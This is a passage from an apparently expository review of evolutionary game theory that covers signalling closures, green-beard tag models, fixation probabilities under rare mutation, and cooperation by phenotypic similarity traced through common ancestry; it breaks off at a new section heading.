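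Neglect and shared ancestry both make cooperation safest while a signal is new, so a graph of cooperation against the age of the signal can't distinguish them. A theory that tracks only averages can reproduce the effect of neglect, which depends only on the frequency of each signal and each response, but not the effect of shared ancestry, which depends on which individuals carry both a given signal and a given response.

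### A bonus for rarity

Abolhasani and colleagues repair their closure by adding two payoff bonuses, without representing either process directly. They leave mutation and noise unchanged and still track two numbers for each signal, its frequency ρ_i and the share x_i of the population that cooperates on seeing it. An agent that cooperates with signal i receives an extra payoff of η(1 − ρ_i), and an agent that emits signal i receives an extra δ(1 − ρ_i). Both bonuses are largest when the signal is very rare and vanish when everyone uses it. They chose this form as the simplest with these properties.

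The table shows η and δ, which are set separately for each game, and the resulting payoffs (R, S, T, P) for an agent responding to a very rare signal. The last column follows from those payoffs.

| Game | η | δ | Payoffs with a very rare signal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.4 | 0.3 | (4.4, 1.4, 5, 1) | Mixture, 40% cooperation |
| Snowdrift | 0.2 | 0.05 | (3.2, 1.2, 5, 0) | Mixture, 40% cooperation |
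| Stag Hunt | 0.1 | 0.05 | (5.1, 0.1, 3, 1) | Full cooperation above 30% |

With these values, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma no longer collapses, and the other two games keep their earlier outcomes. Partial cooperation also survives when Abolhasani and colleagues remove the noise. The signal frequencies are closer to the simulated ones than before. Even without noise, the repaired closure gives a more informative relation between a signal's frequency and its cost than the noiseless independence closure, which concentrated the population on the least costly signal.

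Abolhasani and colleagues call their description "phenomenological", meaning that it reproduces an effect without deriving it from the underlying process. They aimed to test whether temporarily protecting uncommon signals is enough to recover partial cooperation, and they leave a theory of the actual correlations between inherited traits to future work.

### What a bonus of 1.4 does

For a very rare signal, η = 1.4 adds 1.4 to both of a cooperator's payoffs, R and S, and so turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Snowdrift game. Let X again be the chance that a randomly chosen agent cooperates with a random partner. The payoff gap between cooperating with signal i and defecting against it becomes

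−1 − X + 1.4(1 − ρ_i) = 0.4 − X − 1.4ρ_i.

When ρ_i is close to zero, the gap is positive as long as less than 40% of the population cooperates. The gap shrinks as the signal spreads. Even if nobody else cooperates, it reaches zero when ρ_i is 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. If 30% already cooperate, it reaches zero when ρ_i is only about 0.07. Cooperation therefore grows among players with a rare signal and declines once the signal is common, as in the cycle.

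The bonus for emitting a signal has a smaller effect. In this population, a signal's payoff rises by about 0.036 for each additional percentage point of agents who cooperate with it, so a bonus of 0.3 raises the emitter's payoff as much as about eight more percentage points of cooperation would.

The repaired closure does not predict the level of cooperation. For any η between 1 and 2, the balance for very rare signals is X = η − 1, so a modeller can obtain any level from none to full cooperation by choosing η. Setting η to 1.4 gives 40% cooperation, at which independent pairing would produce 48% mixed encounters, 36% mutual defection and 16% mutual cooperation. The simulation has the same order of frequency, but any η between about 1.34 and 1.49 would give that order.

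The bonus can be expressed as the assortment that would have the same effect. With an assortment of a in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the gap is (3a − 1) − (1 − a)X, which is zero at X = 0.4 when a is about 0.41. The correction is therefore equivalent to assuming that, in encounters with emitters of a rare signal, agents who cooperate with it receive cooperation about 41 percentage points more often than agents who defect against it. The repaired closure shows that a bonus of this size is sufficient, but we won't know whether a correlation that large exists until someone measures this difference in the simulation.

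Another weakness is that the closure uses a separate value of η for each of the three games. Abolhasani and colleagues attribute this to differences in the strength of the omitted correlations, but the mechanism is the same in all three games. No single η would work in this closure. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires η above 1. In Snowdrift, the equilibrium fraction of cooperators for rare signals is (1 + η)/3, so an η above 1 would make more than two thirds of the population cooperate, whereas defection is more common than cooperation in the simulations.

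Much of this difference between the games comes from how the closure computes fitness. In the well-mixed simulations, each agent plays exactly one encounter per generation, so the closure should average the exponentials of the payoffs. As the previous section showed, this lowers the Snowdrift balance without signals from a third to about 1.3%.

If we recalculate the bonus with single encounters, the two games look much more alike. For very rare signals, a balance at 40% cooperation requires η = 1.96 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 1.83 in Snowdrift, instead of 1.4 and 0.2. This is because a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 in both games, and e⁵ dominates the other terms in both calculations. One common value of η also roughly reproduces the simulations. With η = 1.9, the Prisoner's Dilemma balances at 22% cooperation and Snowdrift at 55%, while in the Stag Hunt cooperation takes over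 from any starting share. The level for Snowdrift is somewhat too high, and both levels are very sensitive to η. Still, whatever protects cooperation may well be equally strong in the two games, which would fit the finding that mixing them in different proportions hardly changes the level of cooperation.

### How often a response is used

The closure also ignores how often agents use each response, which the previous section treated only for equally common signals. The size of the error follows from the rules of the model. Take two agents who emit the same signals and have identical lists of responses, except that one cooperates with signal i and the other defects. In a share 1 − ρ_i of encounters, the partner emits some other signal and the two agents act alike. They differ only when the partner emits signal i, which happens with probability ρ_i. Partners also treat them alike, because the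 two emit the same signals. Their expected payoffs therefore differ by

ρ_i(π_C − π_D),

where π_C − π_D is −(1 + X) in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The published closure uses π_C − π_D without the factor ρ_i, so selection against cooperating is just as strong for a signal that one agent in a thousand emits as for a signal that everybody emits.

The factor does not depend on linkage, because the derivation makes no assumption about who emits signal i. It also remains when payoffs come from single encounters. When 40% of the population cooperates, the exact reduction in fitness is about 1.3ρ_i, compared with 1.4ρ_i from average payoffs.

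The correction matters little when all signals are equally common, but more when some are very rare. If the whole population of 1,800 emits a signal less than about once per generation, selection on the response to it is weaker than random drift. Mutation then moves the frequency of cooperation in response to that signal towards one half over some 10,000 generations. So a population that has settled on a few common signals could carry many cooperative responses to the rare ones without any correlation between traits.

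Biologists have found a similar weakening of selection in real genes. The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives as single cells for many generations while it has food, then gathers into a multicellular body when it starves. *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe* (de Oliveira, Morales and colleagues, 2019) compared the genomes of 67 strains and identified 1,650 genes that are active almost only in the social stage. These genes varied more between strains than other genes did, evolved faster, and more often carried mutations that cut the protein short.

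Conflict between strains could have explained the variation, since selection might favour different variants depending on which other strains are present. But conflict should mainly increase variation that changes proteins, and the researchers also found more variation at silent sites. They concluded that generations in which these genes are inactive dilute selection on them, and named this the Red King process, after the character who sleeps through most of *Through the Looking-Glass*. In the model, a response to a rare signal is also inactive most of the time, but because suitable partners are lacking. The amoeba study shows that such dilution can detectably affect the genes behind social traits, but it doesn't show that dilution sustains cooperation.

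In an equilibrium, some situations never arise, so selection doesn't act on what players would do in them. Binmore and Samuelson (1999), in *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection*, point out that many equilibria differ only in this untested behaviour, and that small disturbances, or drift, can determine which of them are stable. They therefore argue for including drift in the model. Likewise, in the signalling model, the response to an unused signal makes no difference until somebody emits the signal, and then the response determines whether the signal spreads.

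### Weighting or correlation?

Weighting and the rarity bonus both favour cooperation with rare signals, but at very different speeds. Weighting reduces the penalty for cooperating with a rare signal nearly to zero, but only the bonus turns it into a gain. In a population where almost nobody cooperates, a bonus with η = 1.4 raises the cooperative share of responses to a very rare signal from 1% to one half in about 12 generations. With weighting alone, the increase depends on mutation and chance and takes thousands of generations.

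Because of this slowness, weighting alone can sustain only limited cooperation. Without linkage, selection in the Prisoner's Dilemma only removes cooperative responses, so mutation has to replace them. Mutation raises each share x_i by at most 0.00005 per generation. Summed over all 100 signals, that is at most 0.005, roughly enough to turn one signal from universally refused to universally welcomed every 200 generations.

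Suppose the whole population emits such a welcomed signal. About once every 11 generations, mutation produces an agent that defects against it. This agent earns 5 while the others earn 3, so it has about seven times as many offspring on average, and its descendants are in the majority about four generations later. The signal supports about 15 generations of high cooperation out of every 200, so cooperation averages 7 or 8%. Spreading the population over several welcomed signals makes each of them last longer, but it uses up several at once, so the average doesn't rise.

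The simulation has more cooperation than that. Mixed encounters are the most common of the three kinds, so they make up more than a third of the total. Half of the actions in them are cooperative, so these alone make up more than a sixth of all actions. The estimate is therefore too low by at least a factor of two. The effect of mutation supports the same conclusion. Abolhasani and colleagues found that lower rates of strategy mutation were especially favourable in the well-mixed Prisoner's Dilemma, because they preserve useful response rules. A lower rate should not help if cooperation depends on mutation to replenish neglected responses, but it should help if cooperation depends on families in which signal and response stay together, since mutation breaks them up.

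However, Salahshour reports that a mean-field theory of a slightly simplified version of the 2019 model confirmed the original model's findings. If these include partial cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, then average frequencies were enough to produce it in that model. But selection on each response was much weaker in the 2019 model than in the 2026 one, so neglected responses could drift more.

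My estimate is too crude to settle the matter for the 2026 model.

A direct test would be to run the agent model and randomly shuffle the responses to each signal among the 1,800 agents after each round of reproduction. The shuffle preserves the share that cooperates with each signal, the signal frequencies, the noise and the single encounter per generation. It removes only the association between the signals agents emit and the responses they carry. If cooperation then fell to a few per cent, linkage would explain most of what the independence closure misses in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If cooperation stayed above a sixth, the main causes would be the missing factor ρ_i and the averaging of payoffs, and a closure that corrected both could still assume independence.

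## Rare mutants with new tags in a finite population

The signalling models allow too many combinations of signals and responses for anyone to calculate exactly how linkage affects cooperation. Traulsen and Nowak (2007), in *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, solved a much smaller model in which cooperators also escape from defectors by changing a visible marker. The population is well-mixed and plays a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Because there are few types and mutations are rare, whether cooperators or defectors are more common depends on the payoffs and a single ratio of mutation rates.

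### Green beards and impostors

The model starts from Hamilton's greenbeard genes but also allows impostors, which carry the mark and help nobody. Each individual has one of K tags and either cooperates or defects, so there are 2K types. A cooperator gives up c to provide b to anyone with its own tag and ignores everyone else. A defector helps nobody. Two individuals with the same tag therefore play the donation game, and two with different tags both earn nothing.

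This setup already links an individual's own tag to the tag of those it helps. In the signalling models, an agent could emit signal 37 and cooperate only with agents emitting signal 12, but here a cooperator that turns blue starts helping blue individuals at once. Only the tag and the willingness to help can vary independently.

Individuals copy each other by pairwise comparison. At each step the process picks two individuals at random, and the one picked first adopts the type of the other with probability

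1/(1 + e^(β(π₁ − π₂))),

where π₁ is its own payoff, π₂ is the other's and β is the strength of selection. With equal payoffs it copies half the time. With β = 1 and payoffs that differ by 0.5, it copies a more successful individual 62% of the time and a less successful one 38% of the time. Occasionally an individual mutates to a randomly chosen type instead.

### From red cooperators to blue ones

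Traulsen and Nowak show one simulated run with 50 individuals, b = 1, c = 0.5, β = 1 and a mutation rate of 0.01. Everyone starts as a red cooperator. Red defectors invade at about step 1,200, and soon the whole population defects. At about step 4,500 cooperators with a blue tag establish themselves, and blue defectors invade them at about step 6,000. By step 5,000 each individual has had an average of 100 chances to copy somebody.

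A red defector among red cooperators has an immediate advantage, because it receives 1 from everybody it meets while the cooperators earn about 0.5. A blue cooperator among red defectors has no advantage at first. It neither gives nor receives help, so it earns nothing, like everyone else. If by chance somebody copies it, the two blue cooperators earn something from each other, and their advantage grows with their numbers until a blue defector appears.

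The secret handshakes of Wiseman and Yilankaya go through the same cycle, except that their signal lowers the sender's payoff and a tag doesn't. Traulsen and Nowak wanted to know when cooperators establish new tags faster than defectors exploit the old ones, so that cooperation prevails more than half the time. In the run, defection lasted about 3,300 steps between the two periods of cooperation, and cooperation among blue individuals lasted about 1,500, but these are single episodes from a random process, so we can't answer this question from them.

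### The rare-mutant limit

The calculation becomes manageable if mutation is so rare that each mutant type either takes over the whole population or dies out before the next one appears. The population is then almost always uniform and occasionally jumps from one uniform state to another. To find how much time it spends in each state, we need to know only how often the mutant required for each jump arises and how likely it is to take over.

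*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* uses this limit when the mutation rate is far below 1/N², where N is the population size. *How small are small mutation rates?* (2012) shows that a rate below 1/(N ln N) is enough for most games. In games such as Snowdrift, where two types can coexist for a very long time, the rate must be below e^(−N)/√N, which for 50 individuals is about 3 × 10⁻²³. None of the contests in the tag model is of this kind, so the bound is 1/(N ln N), or about 0.005 for 50 individuals. The simulated run had twice that rate. Its defectors need about a thousand steps to take over, during which about ten more mutants appear, so the run illustrates the cycle but doesn't quite satisfy the theory's assumptions.

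The chance that a single mutant's descendants take over is its fixation probability. Suppose that j individuals are mutants. In one copying step this number can rise by one, fall by one or stay the same. Let γ_j be the chance that it falls divided by the chance that it rises, and let φ_j be the chance that j mutants eventually take over. Because φ_j has to equal the average of the takeover chances one step later, the increase from φ_j to φ_(j+1) is γ_j times the increase from φ_(j−1) to φ_j. The increases start with φ₁, since φ₀ is 0, and add up to 1, since φ_N is 1. A single mutant's fixation probability is therefore

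φ₁ = 1/(1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γ_(N−1)).

If the mutant earns the same as everyone else, every γ_j is 1 and φ₁ is 1/N. For pairwise comparison, γ_j = exp(−βΔ_j), where Δ_j is the mutants' payoff advantage when there are j of them, so a mutant that always earns more has a better than 1/N chance of taking over.

This formula is exact, but a simpler one holds under weak selection, when β is much smaller than 1/N. In a large population,

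φ₁ ≈ 1/N + (β/2) × (the mutants' average payoff − the residents' average payoff),

where each average gives weight one third to encounters with mutants and two thirds to encounters with residents. The weights reflect the whole course of a takeover that starts from one mutant. They give the following fixation probabilities in the tag model. The last column comes from the exact formula, with the payoffs, population size and selection strength of the simulated run.

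| Mutant and residents | Weak selection | In the simulated run |
|---|---|---|
| Defector among cooperators with the same tag | 1/N + βc/2 | 41% |
| Defector among cooperators with another tag | 1/N − β(b − c)/3 | Less than one in a million |
| Cooperator among defectors with the same tag | 1/N − βc/2 | Practically zero |
| Cooperator among defectors with another tag | 1/N + β(b − c)/6 | 7% |

A neutral mutant would take over a population of 50 individuals 2% of the time. A cooperator with a new tag takes over almost four times as often, although it gains nothing until another individual copies it.

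### Risk dominance

The table is easier to use if we pair each takeover with its reverse. In a game between strategies A and B, A is risk-dominant if it earns more than B against a partner who is equally likely to play either. In a game like the Stag Hunt, the risk-dominant strategy is the one that wins from the larger range of starting points. With the payoffs (5, 0, 3, 1), hunting stag is risk-dominant because 5 + 0 is more than 3 + 1 or, equivalently, because its threshold of one third is below one half. In Bergstrom's version, where the threshold is three quarters, hunting hare is risk-dominant.

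Under weak selection in a large population, the fixation probability of A minus that of B is β/2 times the difference between these two sums. With pairwise comparison, the risk-dominant strategy has the higher fixation probability at any strength of selection.

If a cooperator and a defector have the same tag, the sums are (b − c) − c and b + 0, so the defector is ahead by 2c. If their tags differ, the cooperator earns b − c with its own type and all other payoffs are zero, so the cooperator is ahead by b − c. Most of this advantage comes from cooperators resisting defectors with another tag, which contributes β(b − c)/3 in the table. Their ability to invade with a new tag contributes half as much.

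### The condition for cooperation

Let u be the rate of mutations that change only the strategy and v the rate of those that change both strategy and tag. Each rate is the same for cooperators and defectors. Mutations that change only the tag leave cooperators as cooperators and defectors as defectors, so they don't affect the balance between the two.

The population spends more time cooperating if it switches from defection to cooperation at a higher rate than in the other direction. Each switching rate is a mutation rate multiplied by a fixation probability. The 1/N terms cancel, which leaves v(b − c) on the side of cooperation and 2uc on the side of defection. Cooperators are therefore more abundant on average if

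b/c > 1 + 2u/v.

If every mutation that changes the strategy also changes the tag, u is zero and any b above c is enough. If mutations hardly ever change both, v is close to zero and no realistic benefit is enough.

Suppose now that a mutant is equally likely to become any of the other types. Then only one type differs from a given one in strategy alone, and K − 1 types differ in both strategy and tag, so v = (K − 1)u and the condition becomes

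b/c > (K + 1)/(K − 1).

Traulsen and Nowak also reach this by adding two payoff matrices. With the cooperator in the top row and the defector in the bottom row, they are

same tag: (b − c, −c) and (b, 0)

different tags: (b − c, 0) and (0, 0).

Contests between different tags occur K − 1 times as often, so the second matrix is multiplied by K − 1 and added to the first. The sum has rows (K(b − c), −c) and (b, 0). Cooperation is risk-dominant in this game if K(b − c) − c > b, which rearranges to the same condition.

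With a single tag the condition can't hold, as expected for an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. With two tags the benefit must be more than three times the cost, with three tags more than twice, and with 11 tags more than 1.2 times. With very many tags the benefit only has to exceed the cost, a limit that Traulsen and Nowak call "altruistic freedom".

The condition determines which strategy is more common, but under weak selection the difference is tiny. *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* (Antal, Traulsen and colleagues, 2008) gives a formula for the average frequencies. With ten tags, b = 2, c = 1, very rare mutation and a selection strength of 0.1/N, cooperators make up about 50.9% of the population, even though b/c is well above the threshold of 1.22.

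Under stronger selection, the threshold number of tags is higher. The simulated run used b/c = 2, for which the condition favours cooperators when there are more than three tags. With the exact fixation probabilities in the last column of the table, however, cooperation would prevail about 36% of the time with four tags, and more than half the time only with seven or more. At this strength of selection, a defector with the cooperators' tag takes over so easily that cooperators need many more new tags to compensate.

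### One gene or two

The ratio u/v depends on how inheritance works, so the same game can give opposite results in biology and in culture. Traulsen and Nowak first consider a string of L + 1 bits, each of which flips with probability μ at reproduction. One bit determines the strategy and the other L determine the tag, which allows 2^L tags. A change of strategy alone needs one flip, but a change of both needs two. Neglecting double mutations within the tag, u/v is (1 − μ)/(Lμ), and the condition is

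b/c > 1 + 2(1 − μ)/(Lμ).

Ten tag bits give 1,024 possible tags. With a mutation rate of 0.001 per bit, the benefit must be about 200 times the cost. If mutants were equally likely to become any type, the threshold would be only 1.002 times the cost. So the number of possible tags matters far less than whether defectors can switch to a new tag and to cooperation in one step.

In a second genetic model, the same stretch of DNA affects both traits. The strategy depends on whether the first n bits contain an even or odd number of ones, so flipping any one of them changes it. The last m bits determine the tag, and the two regions share L bits. A flip in the shared region changes both traits, so u/v is (n − L)/L and the condition becomes b/c > (2n − L)/L. With n = 10, the threshold is 3 if L = 5 and 19 if L = 1.

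Traulsen and Nowak cite real genes that control both a tag and the help that goes with it. One of their examples is cell adhesion in the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, where they consider cheating impossible because the same stickiness provides both the tag and the help. However, *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum* describes the amoeba's adhesion gene *csaA* as an imperfect green beard and notes that cells without it cheat.

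Equal mutation rates between all types are more plausible for culture. Somebody who finds that cooperation among reds no longer works may both give up on red and try to start cooperation among blues. Traulsen and Nowak give peer-to-peer file sharing as one example, where people who share can found a new network when too many others download without sharing.

### Why uniformity matters

Cooperators gain from a new tag only while the tag indicates who will help. Suppose 10% of the population are blue cooperators and the rest are red defectors. The cooperators earn 0.1(b − c) and the defectors earn nothing. An independence closure has the same frequencies, 10% blue and 10% cooperators, but assumes that only one blue individual in ten cooperates. Two random individuals share a tag 82% of the time, so in the closure cooperators earn 0.82c less than defectors. The closure gives cooperators a lower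 payoff than defectors for any mixture of tags, so it predicts that cooperation always declines.

A closure could include this correlation by tracking all 2K types, as the replicator equation does when it treats each combination of tag and strategy as a separate type. This would not sustain cooperation, because within each tag defectors receive as much help as cooperators and give none, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors falls at a rate of c times the frequency of the tag. In an infinite population with no extinction, any blue defectors present at the start persist and multiply as soon as blue cooperators become common. Cooperators need tags whose defectors have died out, which only happens in finite populations.

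Mutation keeps reintroducing those defectors. Antal, Traulsen and colleagues derived a condition that holds under weak selection at any mutation rate, for games with any number of strategies. They used the Moran process, in which one individual at a time reproduces according to its payoff and its offspring replaces a random individual, and found almost identical results for pairwise comparison. If u now stands for the probability that an offspring takes a random one of the 2K types, and we insert the payoffs of the tag game, the condition becomes

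b/c > 1 + (2 + Nu)/(K − 1).

When Nu is close to zero, this reduces to the earlier threshold. Population size and mutation rate affect the threshold only through their product, which is roughly the number of mutants per generation. With 100 individuals and a mutation rate of 0.01, the threshold is 4 for two tags and 1.33 for ten. With 10,000 individuals and the same rate, it is 103 for two tags and 12.3 for ten. To offset a larger population, the number of tags has to grow in proportion to it.

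The added term can be understood from the case of frequent mutation. All 2K types are then about equally common, so about half the wearers of every tag cooperate and a player's tag does not predict its strategy. Cooperators then earn c/K less than defectors, as in the independence closure. The closure is therefore correct in the limit of frequent mutation and weak selection, and the rare-mutant theory is correct when mutation is rare.

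Traulsen and Nowak's simulations with 100 individuals show the same tendency at a selection strength of 0.1. The critical benefit-to-cost ratio was higher at a mutation rate of 0.01 than at 0.001, and at both rates it fell as the number of tags rose. Cooperation still evolved at high mutation rates when the benefit was large enough relative to the cost.

Rarity is also harder to define for cultural mutations than for genetic ones. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) points out that in models of learning, the mutation rate depends on how often people revise their strategies. In the signalling simulations by Abolhasani and colleagues, 1,800 agents produced more than three mutants per generation, so the rare-mutant limit would not apply.

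### Which mutations are possible

Because the result depends so heavily on u/v, a critic can object that it comes mostly from the assumption about mutations. If each change of both tag and strategy were ten times rarer than a change of strategy alone, the threshold with ten tags would rise from 1.22 to 3.2, even though the game and the number of tags stayed the same.

Traulsen and Nowak had already noticed a related problem. As selection becomes vanishingly weak, any difference between the rates of mutation towards cooperation and towards defection determines which is more common, whatever the payoffs. Without selection, cooperators would make up a third of the population if the rate of mutation towards defection were twice the rate towards cooperation. Their analysis therefore requires the two rates to be equal.

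García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, show that such differences also matter at finite selection strengths. In a contest between two strategies, a large enough difference in mutation rates can outweigh any payoff disadvantage, but the required difference grows exponentially with population size and selection strength. With 100 individuals, a selection strength of β = 0.1 and a shortfall of 1 in the sum that defines risk dominance, mutations towards the weaker strategy would have to be about 150 times as frequent as those away from it.

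They then compared two kinds of mutation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where partners meet several times. They coded each of eight strategies with three bits, which set the first move, the response to cooperation and the response to defection. When every strategy could mutate to every other with equal probability, tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, was the most common over a wide range of selection strengths. When mutations could flip only one bit, unconditional defection overtook tit-for-tat at a much lower strength of selection. Unconditional defection is two flips away from tit-for-tat, much as a red defector is two mutations away from a blue cooperator when tag and strategy have separate genes.

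In another of their models, individuals can invest in a public good, punish those who don't, or stay out of the game. Populations cycle from cooperation through defection to abstention and back. If abstainers rarely mutate into participants, a population can spend most of its time abstaining, even under very strong selection. The larger the population, the rarer those mutations have to be for this to happen, because cooperators who punish defectors last longer in large populations.

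García and Traulsen didn't study tags, so their results don't measure how fragile the tag model is, but they do make it hard to treat equal mutation rates as a neutral default. In both games, alternatives that García and Traulsen considered reasonable reduced cooperation. For tags, the formula b/c > 1 + 2u/v makes the dependence on the two mutation rates explicit, and researchers who could estimate those rates in a real population could use it directly.

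### Tags in space

Jansen and van Baalen (2006), in *Altruism through beard chromodynamics*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about genes. In their model, altruism disappears if it is always inherited together with the tag, or "beard", because the dynamics are highly unstable. If two loosely coupled genes determine the beard and the altruism, many beard colours coexist and altruism persists even in weakly structured populations.

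Traulsen and Nowak attribute the difference to space. They estimate that in a well-mixed population with the mutation rates of Jansen and van Baalen's model, cooperation would require a very large benefit-to-cost ratio, however many tags there are. In the spatial model, tags support high levels of cooperation even where local interaction alone would not. Cooperation on a single tag can also be permanent in space, whereas it is always temporary in a well-mixed population.

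The results may also be closer than they look, because in both models cooperation depends on a supply of altruists with new tags. In a uniform population of red defectors, only a mutation that changes both traits can produce a blue cooperator. Where many colours coexist, a few blue defectors are present, and a change of strategy alone can turn one of them into a blue cooperator. The rare-mutant limit rules out this second route by assuming that at most two types are present at once. The finding that one gene must control both traits is therefore established only within that limit.

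Local interaction doesn't always make tags more useful to cooperators. *Evil green beards* (2014) models tags in a population where similar individuals tend to meet. When this assortment is low, the population cycles as usual between cooperation within a tag and defection. When it is high enough for indiscriminate cooperation to evolve without tags, individuals use tags to withhold help from those who look different, which undermines the general cooperation.

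The second route doesn't require space either. *Evolution of Cooperation by phenotypic similarity* (Antal, Ohtsuki and colleagues, 2008) models a well-mixed population in which strategy and tag mutate independently and tags change in small steps along a line. It finds that cooperators are favoured once b/c exceeds about 2.16, provided that tags mutate often and strategies rarely.

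## Cooperation among similar individuals with common ancestors

The threshold of about 2.16 comes from a model whose population almost always contains many tags, so the rare-mutant limit doesn't apply. In *Evolution of Cooperation by phenotypic similarity*, Antal and colleagues calculate the association between tag and strategy in such a population by tracing family trees backwards. They call the tag a phenotype, the biological term for any observable trait, such as size or colour.

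### A cluster that wanders

Each of N individuals has a whole number as its phenotype and is a cooperator or a defector. As in Traulsen and Nowak's tag model, cooperators give up c to provide b only to individuals with the same phenotype, and defectors help nobody. Reproduction follows the Wright–Fisher process, as in the signalling simulations. An offspring's phenotype is one step below its parent's with probability v, one step above with probability v, and otherwise the same. The offspring takes a random strategy instead of its parent's with probability u. The two kinds of mutation are independent, so the rules don't tie any phenotype to a strategy.

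If payoffs have no effect on reproduction, the population forms a cluster that wanders along the line of phenotypes. Mutation spreads the cluster out, but its members stay close together because they all descend from a fairly recent common ancestor. The standard deviation of their phenotypes is √(2Nv), or about 7 for 100 individuals with v = 1/4. The cluster sometimes splits, but in the long run only one piece survives.

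### Following two lineages back

Two individuals each have a parent drawn at random from the N individuals in the previous generation, so they have the same parent with probability 1/N. If they don't, their parents have the same parent with probability 1/N, and so on back in time. The two lineages coalesce when they reach a shared ancestor. This happens N generations back on average, and in a large population the waiting time follows an exponential distribution.

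Suppose two individuals' shared ancestor lived t generations ago. Since then, each lineage has taken a random walk along the phenotypes, and the two individuals have the same phenotype if the walks end in the same place. For large t, the chance of this is proportional to 1/√t. If neither lineage has drawn a new strategy, the two individuals have the same one, and otherwise their strategies match half the time. When strategy mutation is rare, with rate u per generation, the chance that their strategies differ is about ut.

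Phenotype and strategy mutate independently, so for two individuals whose common ancestor lived a given time t ago, sharing a phenotype and sharing a strategy are independent events. When t is unknown, the two events are correlated, because a shared phenotype suggests a recent common ancestor, which makes a shared strategy more likely.

Averaging over t turns this into numbers. Let ν = 2Nv, the average number of phenotype mutants per generation in the whole population, and let μ = 2Nu. In a large population the chance that two individuals share a phenotype is

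z = 1/√(1 + 4ν),

and the chance that they share both phenotype and strategy is

g = ½ [1/√(1 + 4ν) + 1/√((1 + μ)(1 + μ + 4ν))].

The first term in g is what would remain if strategies were purely random. The second comes from pairs in which neither lineage has drawn a new strategy since their common ancestor. With 100 individuals and v = 1/4, ν is 50 and z is 7%, so a cooperator has about seven others to help.

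The common ancestor of two individuals with the same phenotype lived on average N(1 + 2ν)/(1 + 4ν) generations ago. In the example, this average is 50 generations, compared with 100 for a random pair. More frequent phenotype mutation can't reduce this average below N/2, because lineages moving along a phenotype line repeatedly return to the same phenotype.

### Why payoffs drop out

These probabilities describe a population in which payoffs don't matter, but they also apply to a game under weak selection. Suppose an individual's fitness is 1 + δπ, where π is its payoff and δ is small. Mutation moves the share of cooperators towards one half, and selection raises or lowers it. The two effects balance in the long run, so cooperators make up more than half of the population on average exactly when selection raises their share on average.

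In any given state of the population, the push from selection is δ times a difference in payoffs. Its long-run average also depends on how often the population visits each state. Payoffs change those frequencies only in proportion to δ, so the resulting correction to the average push is of order δ² and becomes negligible relative to the push as δ approaches zero. Antal and colleagues can therefore average the payoff difference over the states of a population in which payoffs have no effect.

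The argument works because the push is exactly zero in every state when δ is zero, which is not true of every model. In a large population, the argument also requires δ to be much smaller than 1/N.

### The third individual

Selection favours cooperators when they earn more than the population average. A cooperator receives b from each cooperator with its phenotype and gives up c for everyone with its phenotype, so its own earnings depend on pairs of individuals and contribute bg − cz to this comparison.

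The population's average payoff is harder to calculate. Each act of help adds b − c to the total payoff, so the average depends on how often a cooperator shares a phenotype with someone. To compare it with the cooperators' total payoff, we must multiply the average by the number of cooperators. But a population with many cooperators also has many acts of help, so the average of the product does not equal the product of the averages.

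The calculation therefore needs three random individuals. Let h be the chance that the first has the same strategy as the second and the same phenotype as the third. The condition for cooperators to be more common than defectors is then

bg − cz > (b − c)h.

Individuals still play the game in pairs, unlike in the group games discussed later. The third individual matters only because selection depends on how each individual does relative to the whole population.

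Three lineages are enough to calculate h, which involves the strategies of the first and second individuals and the phenotypes of the first and third. Each pair of lineages is equally likely to coalesce first. This takes N/3 generations on average, and the remaining two lineages then take another N on average. If the first and third lineages coalesce first, the phenotypes have had less time to diverge than the strategies. If the first and second coalesce first, the strategies have had less time. If the second and third coalesce first, both comparisons go back to the older ancestor. Averaging over the three cases and the waiting times gives h.

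When phenotype mutation is frequent and strategy mutation rare, the results are simple:

g = z(1 − Nu/2)

h = z[1 − Nu(2 + √3)/4].

Two individuals whose common ancestor lived t generations ago differ in strategy with a chance of about ut, so these expressions can be read as times since a common ancestor. For two individuals with the same phenotype, that time is N/2 generations. For the first and second individuals it is about 0.933N, compared with N for a random pair, because the first individual shares a phenotype with someone. Individuals who often share a phenotype are in the crowded part of the cluster, and are on average slightly more closely related to everybody.

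In terms of these ages, the condition is b(0.933 − 0.5) > 0.933c, or

b/c > 1 + 2/√3 ≈ 2.155,

which Antal and colleagues round to 2.16 in their text.

Leaving out any of the correlations changes the threshold. If phenotype and strategy were independent, both g and h would equal z times the chance of sharing a strategy, and no benefit would be large enough to favor cooperation. Including the correlation within pairs but treating the second individual as unrelated to the match gives a threshold of 2, which is close to the exact value. The error grows when phenotypes change rarely. With one phenotype mutant every ten generations, the pair calculation gives a threshold of 7, while the exact threshold is 9.6.

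### Simulations and relatedness

Antal and colleagues checked the theory by simulating the Wright–Fisher process at many population sizes to find the benefit-to-cost ratio at which the share of cooperators passes one half. They set v = 1/2, so that every offspring differs from its parent, and u = 1/(2N), so that one offspring draws a random strategy every two generations on average. The simulated ratios match the exact formula for finite populations, which confirms the algebra, including the step with three lineages. For large populations the formula gives about 2.57, higher than 2.155 because strategy mutation isn't rare at this rate.

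The threshold can also be written as Hamilton's rule, b/c > 1/R. Here R is (G − Ḡ)/(1 − Ḡ), where G is the chance that two individuals with the same phenotype share a strategy, and Ḡ is the chance that one of them shares a strategy with a random third individual. Ḡ gives more weight to individuals who share their phenotype with many others, unlike the usual average over random pairs. In the most favourable case R is 0.46, a little below the relatedness of full siblings. With the usual average, R would be exactly 1/2 and the threshold would be 2.

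Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, resist calling this kin selection. They describe the mechanism as clustering, in this case among phenotypes, and argue that assortment results from a mechanism rather than being one. Both descriptions give the same threshold, so calculating it can't settle the disagreement.

### The three dilemmas

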